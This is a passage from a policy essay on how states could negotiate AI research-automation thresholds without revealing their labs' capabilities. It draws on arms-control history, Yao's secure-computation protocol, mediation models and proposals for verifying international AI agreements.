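Officials found it hard to look willing without saying anything of substance. In December 1970, according to the National Security Council's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970), they rejected their delegation's request for a substantive position on "non-limited nuclear systems". They also asked a working group to find a new name for the systems. Routines work best for questions that a delegation can leave unanswered without stopping the talks, such as how automated its labs are.

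### Negotiating before anyone knows who will be bound

If two states agree on a threshold before either knows whose lab will reach it first, their positions reveal little about their labs. The uncertainty can also make agreement easier. Suppose a trigger gives each state a benefit of 3 by reducing a shared danger, but the state whose lab has to pause loses 5. A state that knows it will have to pause loses 2 overall and refuses, while one that thinks the chances are even expects to gain 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and accepts. A state would accept as long as it put its chance of having to pause below 60 percent.

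The missile talks show how soon that opportunity can pass. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, refused to lock in the American lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a negotiating position in August 1968, after the first MIRV test. Kieninger argues that the two sides could have limited MIRVs only before either had tested them enough to have a working system.

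With AI, both sides already have a fair idea of who is ahead. Finke assumes that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months. A US delegation could therefore expect its labs to reach most thresholds first, and might estimate that it has a more than 60 percent chance of having to pause. The tactic may still work for distant milestones, because a seven-month lead is less likely to last that long.

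Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that leading AI labs can change global security faster than states can design rules, which is another reason to negotiate early. But states that negotiate early know less about what they need to control. They may choose a measure that turns out to be useless, and revising it later would bring back all the usual ways that talks reveal a state's AI capabilities.

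### Who sits at the table

Diplomats who have never seen a lab's figures can't reveal them through their reactions. At earlier talks between the United States and China, Beijing sent Foreign Ministry officials without technical backgrounds, which greatly limited what the talks could achieve, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*. The institute, a Washington think tank that warns against binding agreements on AI, makes the same complaint about the American side under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments discussed AI in September during consultations on the economy and trade.

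The delegations in the missile talks differed in a similar way. The U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* describes the American approach as mainly analytical and technical, and the Soviet approach as mainly political. In a transcript from the National Security Archive, a former Soviet official recalls that the military did not always tell the negotiators everything. This secrecy protected Soviet information, but negotiators who don't know their own forces can't judge whether a proposed limit would affect those forces.

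Strict control from the capital has similar drawbacks. According to Tal's *SALT begins*, Smith had to clear his statements with Washington during the first round. This made careless remarks less likely but slowed every answer. In trigger talks, B could compare how long different answers took.

One compromise would be to send experts who understand AI research but have never seen a lab's private data, such as university scientists. They could explain why a test is easy to game or a base year makes no sense. Officials at home who know the labs' figures would check each draft and reply only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The delegation would need more rounds to find acceptable wording, and B would still see which drafts were rejected.

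Careful proposals do little good if B can overhear the other side's delegation discussing them. In Helsinki, American security officers suspected that Soviet agents were eavesdropping on the U.S. delegation's offices from apartment buildings no more than 100 yards away.

### Leaks at home

The Helsinki delegations agreed to ban all press announcements and background briefings, but within days Time magazine published an account of the opening sessions, including the coin toss and the main American arguments. It also reported that the Americans had complained about Soviet MIRVs, though according to Kieninger neither side raised the subject. Such stories can mislead a rival as well as inform it.

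The column *SALT secrecy and advisers* recounts that the New York Times described the American offer on its front page on 23 July 1971. The next day, Nixon met two aides about leaks from the talks, and the transcript, *July 24, 1971 Conversation Between Nixon, Krogh and Ehrlichman*, mentions a polygraph. Moscow already knew the formal American offer. Such a story does more damage when it reveals a fallback position or which officials wanted a different offer.

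Legislators need some of this information to do their job. In March 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1978) that he had strong reservations about publishing parts of his testimony on American and Soviet positions. The committee's chairman, John Sparkman, had asked for a version with fewer deletions. A government can brief fewer people, but senators who know little about a treaty may be less willing to approve it. Nixon and Kissinger went further and hid their private channel from senior American national security officials, so those officials could not leak it or point out its mistakes.

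Companies would be a bigger problem in trigger talks than they were in missile talks, because they own much of the secret information and would bear the cost of a pause. If a government asks five labs whether they could accept a 50 percent threshold and only one starts lobbying against it, B may learn which lab is closest to reaching it. The government could ask every lab the same questions about several thresholds, including some it doesn't intend to propose. That would hide its real position from both the labs and B, but the labs' answers would be less useful if they didn't know which threshold mattered.

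These leaks would probably hurt the United States more than China, which controls its press more tightly and has no legislature that publishes disputes with ministers. American delegations therefore have more reason to use figures that are already public.

### Ranking the tactics

The table lists the tactics from the best trade-off between secrecy and agreement to the worst. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured these effects in talks about AI.

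| Tactic | What it hides | What it costs | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow published figures or text | Most of the link between a proposal and a lab's level | The figure may suit neither side | Argument |
| Settle structure before numbers | The level, until late in the talks | The structure may dictate the numbers | Missile talks, 1971 |
| Put a menu in the agreement | The state's type, until it chooses | The rival must sign without knowing and may withdraw | Theory |
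| Negotiate early | Nearly everything, if neither side knows who will be bound | The measure may prove useless | Theory; missile talks suggest the chance passes quickly |
| Hold unofficial talks | The government's position | No commitments; experts may say too much | Argument |
| Start with small exchanges | Anything the parties leave out | Little progress on the threshold | New START |
| Exchange positions simultaneously | Only how each side would react to the other's offer | Low, unless the positions are far apart | Argument |
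| Send only diplomats | Technical details they don't know | Weak or unworkable definitions | Earlier US-China talks |
| Give fixed replies | Almost everything | Almost any chance of agreement, if used throughout | Missile talks, 1968–1973 |

Negotiating early would rank first if neither side had any idea who was ahead. Fixed replies would rank much higher for a state that wanted to learn about its rival and did not care whether the talks succeeded.

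Several of these tactics work well together. Two governments could use small exchanges to agree on how to count automated work, then settle the duties, and finally choose a threshold from a published list. They could give fixed replies to direct questions about their labs. Both would need to announce that routine at the start and follow it from the first question, because a delegation that refused to answer only once its lab neared the threshold would reveal that the lab was close.

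## Can encryption or a neutral body compare positions without exposing them?

When two states exchange opening figures simultaneously, each still learns what the other wants. Secure computation, a set of cryptographic methods, avoids this by letting two parties calculate a joint result from private figures without showing those figures to each other or anyone else. States A and B could use it to find out whether any threshold suits them both before either names one.

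### The millionaires' problem

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), the computer scientist Andrew Yao imagined two millionaires who want to know which is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. One of his solutions compares two whole numbers from 1 to 10, so it would also work for thresholds in steps of 10 percent. Suppose A will accept no threshold below 60 percent and B will accept none above 70. A's number is then 6 and B's is 7. A deal is possible if B's number is at least as large as A's.

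B first publishes a key that lets anyone encrypt a number, though only B can decrypt it. Then:

1. A picks a large random number and encrypts it with B's key. It subtracts 5 from the result, which is one less than its own number, and sends that to B.
2. B decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one it received. The sixth gives A's random number, but all ten results look random to B, so B cannot tell which one A picked.
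3. B divides the ten results by a prime number and keeps the remainders. Because its own number is 7, it leaves the first seven alone and adds 1 to each of the last three. It sends A the list and the prime.
4. A divides its random number by the same prime and compares the remainder with the sixth entry. They match, so B's number must be at least 6. A tells B that a deal is possible.

A cannot tell which of the other nine entries B changed, because it never knew their original values. B sent only remainders because A could have encrypted the full numbers again to see which ones no longer fitted.

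Yao proved that a private protocol exists for any yes-or-no question about two private numbers. The states could therefore enter whole ranges. If A would accept 60 to 90 percent and B 30 to 70, the ranges overlap because A's lowest figure is below B's highest and B's lowest is below A's highest. One computation can check both conditions and report only whether both hold.

The states would then need to choose a specific threshold. Yao suggested "oblivious negotiation", in which the buyer and seller of a house each enter a bargaining strategy and learn only the outcome. But the outcome can reveal the other side's strategy. If the protocol always chose the midpoint between A's minimum of 60 and B's maximum of 70, A would see 65 and could work out B's maximum exactly (2 × 65 − 60 = 70). Yao's methods also allow a random choice among the thresholds both would accept, which reveals less. If the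 result were 60, A would know only that B's maximum was 60 or higher.

### What a yes or no gives away

Suppose B would accept any threshold up to 50 percent, and the protocol finds no overlap. B now knows that A's minimum is above 50, although encryption hides how far above. If seven in ten near states and three in ten far states have a minimum that high, B's estimate of the probability that A is near rises from 0.40 to 0.61, as it did after the open proposal of 75 percent in the earlier example.

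The answer can occasionally reveal the other side's exact position. Suppose thresholds are set in ten-percent steps and B would accept anything up to 90 percent. If the answer is "no overlap", A's minimum must be 100 percent. B learns less if it would accept only 40 to 60 percent, because "no overlap" could then mean that A wants a higher threshold or a lower one.

Repeated runs add up. If A's minimum is 70 percent and A enters it honestly every time, B can find it by changing its own maximum:

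| B's entry | Answer | What A's minimum could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No overlap | 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 |
| 80 | Overlap | 60, 70 or 80 |
| 60 | No overlap | 70 or 80 |
| 70 | Overlap | 70 |

B would need at most four answers to find A's minimum on a ten-step scale, and at most seven on a scale of 100. A would notice that the answer had changed although its own entry had not, but by then B would have learned something. The states could allow only one run, or make each side lock in its entry beforehand. Neither rule would help much if the trigger needed new terms every year, because B could enter 60 percent every year and see when A's minimum passed it.

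The entries may also be false. Yao noted that no protocol can stop a party from behaving as if it had a different number. A protocol can only make other kinds of cheating almost certain to fail. Suppose A's true minimum is 60 percent and B's true maximum is 70, but each enters a figure 10 points tougher in the hope of better terms. A enters 70 and B enters 60, so the protocol reports no overlap even though a deal is possible. B could also enter 50 to find out whether A's minimum is higher, without revealing its own limit.

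Checking the entries would be difficult. The lowest threshold a government would accept is a preference, so no record can prove it. A state could in principle support its claim about a lab's level of automation with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. But some checks depend on information from outside the computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the examples of a physician's judgement on whether an employee is fit for work and a laboratory test of an AI-designed drug. It cites earlier results showing that quick checks have limits in such cases even when privacy doesn't matter. Deciding whether a researcher or an AI system really chose an experiment may need a similar judgement, and whoever makes it would probably have to see the lab's logs.

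### What a mediator can hide

A mediator can make honesty worthwhile by choosing carefully what to recommend. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two states that dispute a prize and may fight over it. Each is strong or weak and knows only its own strength. The mediator questions each state in private, then recommends how to divide the prize. Either state can reject the recommendation.

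To illustrate the model, suppose the prize is worth 100, each state has a 60 percent chance of being strong, and war destroys 20 of the prize's value. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state expects 70 and the weak one expects 10. Two states of equal strength expect 40 each. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 from war, so it would reject an equal split, which would give it 50.

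The mediator can follow this rule:

| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 two times in three, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 four times in nine, otherwise quits, and they fight |

A strong state that hears "50–50" cannot be sure whether its rival is strong or weak. It puts the chance that the rival is weak at one in three, so it expects 50 from war and has no reason to fight. If it knew the rival was weak, it would fight for 70. A weak state expects 42 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, because a false claim might make the mediator quit and leave it to fight a strong rival.

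War breaks out 20 percent of the time under this rule. If the mediator always recommended a 70–30 split to unequal states, weak states would have more reason to pretend to be strong. The mediator would have to quit more often to deter them, raising the chance of war to 30 percent. Adding some noise to the advice therefore protects the weak state's secret and makes peace more likely.

Hörner and colleagues show that such a mediator can prevent war as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision. The mediator also does better than simple direct talks when war is very destructive or the states are very unsure of each other's strength. In talks about a trigger, each state could privately tell a mediator how automated its labs are, and the mediator could recommend one of a few thresholds. The mediator would sometimes give a near and a far state the same advice as two near states, so that neither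 could work out the other's position.

The mediator has to be neutral, keep the states' secrets and be willing to walk away, which may be hard for someone whose job is to get an agreement. Whether mediation helps also depends on the type of secret. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in private mediation when each side's secret was its own cost of war. A's level of automation affects B directly, as military strength does in the model, so mediation might help there. It would probably help less if A's secret were how much a domestic lobby disliked the threshold.

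Secure computation could in principle replace the mediator, since it can produce random recommendations as well as fixed ones. Each state would enter its report, and a jointly approved program would apply the rule, including the rule for ending the talks. No person would know both secrets. But the threat of ending the talks would deter lying only if the governments didn't restart them soon afterward.

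### The danger of a penetrated neutral body

A neutral body could also check compliance and report only the result. Coe and Vaynman suggest that this could, in principle, remove the conflict between transparency and security. But they add that a state may refuse because it suspects the body of favouring its rival and covering up the rival's cheating, or because it fears that the rival's spies will infiltrate the body, as American spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

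A body that only compared thresholds would need far less access than the inspectors in Iraq needed. A few officials could do the work without visiting a lab, then destroy their notes. But they would briefly know both states' limits, and a spy among them could expose either one. A state that expected a leak might give the body false limits that it didn't mind its rival seeing, which would make the comparison worthless.

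With secure computation, nobody holds both states' figures, so there is no single place to steal them from. Each state still has to protect its own computers and trust the mathematics. Yao's protocols depend on functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If someone later found a way to reverse them, a rival that had recorded the messages might be able to recover the figures.

### The sensor at Votkinsk

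The United States and the Soviet Union faced a physical version of the problem under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. American inspectors could watch the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains, but could not go inside. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters. However, the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

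The inspectors needed to know only whether a missile leaving the plant was an SS-20. Coe and Vaynman describe the solution as a sensor that would identify the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. In practice, the inspectors could learn more than whether a missile was an SS-20. Soviet negotiators had proposed that the Americans use devices to weigh, measure and image railcars, and the Americans could use the results to work out the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look at the missile.

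The US-Soviet *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* allowed the inspected state to bar a device from an inspection site if the device could do things unrelated to the treaty and the inspectors could not persuade the escorts that they needed it.

The two sides still argued over CargoScan, the large X-ray machine used for imaging. The Americans declared it ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures, the joint operating procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about which design details the X-rays might reveal. On 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. The Americans kept watch over it until 9 March, when the inspectors looked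 inside the canister and the Soviets sent the railcar on without a scan.

Two more railcars left without scans that day, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns. By the end of March, the machine was scanning missiles, according to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

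Agreeing on a narrow question had therefore not settled what the machine could record or how the inspectors would store the results. Two states that tried an automation test before signing an agreement would have to settle the same things. Even if the test reported only whether a lab was above 50 percent, they would have to decide what happened to the logs used to produce that answer.

### Thresholds for warhead material

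Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, worked on a stricter yes-or-no system. It would let the agency confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from nuclear weapons without learning how the weapons were designed. An "information barrier" would keep the detector readings from the inspectors, who would see only a green or red light for each test.

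One test was whether the container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The exact mass in a weapon component could be classified, so the threshold had to be low enough for a pass to reveal nothing secret. Suppose a component contains 4 units. A pass at a threshold of 1 unit would tell inspectors little they had not already assumed, while a pass at 3.9 and a fail at 4.1 would reveal the mass almost exactly. But at a threshold of 1, a state could pass with just over a quarter of the material, so lowering the threshold to protect the secret also weakens the assurance inspectors get. The project ended before the IAEA began any such inspections.

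An automation trigger would make this compromise harder, because a threshold that reveals little is also a poor warning. If B is already 95 percent sure that A's best lab is above 25 percent automation, a test at 25 gives B only about 0.29 bits of information on average. If B thinks the lab is equally likely to be above or below 50 percent, a test at 50 gives a full bit. The second test is more useful for a trigger because B is less sure of the result. The states could still use the first kind to try out their equipment before they agree on a threshold.

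### Filterability and the tools available

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes "filterability" as a requirement for monitoring AI. The information that shows compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need would not meet this requirement. Nor would a detector that shows only a green light, unless the inspected state could check that no other information leaves it.

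Daley wants designers to test how much a system leaks when a rival repeats its questions or combines the answers with other information. Both tests would be useful for a private comparison of thresholds. B could combine a "no overlap" result with satellite images of a new data centre or reports of a hiring drive, and learn more than from either alone. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley considers filterability unproven against a state.

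Two governments could already compare their threshold ranges on ordinary computers, because the calculation is tiny and neither has to trust the other's machine. Checking what happens inside labs is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data centre computations are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre, verified by both sides, for running private computations.

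In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that many of the necessary technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested. They expect states to be able to evade checks based on chips and external sensors until research makes substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart had warned that existing chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states, though they thought physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology. However, inspections would expose much of the information that the technology is meant to protect.

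*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design that aims to avoid any processor both sides must trust. A device computes hashes, or digital fingerprints, of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, and the inspecting state receives only the hashes. It can later select some of them and have a protected facility check the original data. A passive splitter in the optical cable lets the inspected state see exactly what the other side receives, much as filterability requires. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

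The device is still a proposal, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Hashes could also help negotiators set a threshold. If labs handed over hashes of their automation logs before negotiators agreed on a figure, they could not rewrite the logs undetected once they knew the figure. The hashes would not show whether the original logs were accurate, or how much of the research AI had done.

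These tools also cannot produce an agreement that neither side wants. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. If Moscow would privately have accepted up to five and Washington as few as four, a secret comparison could have shown that a deal on the number was possible. If three and seven were their real limits, the comparison would only have confirmed that their positions did not overlap, which both already knew.
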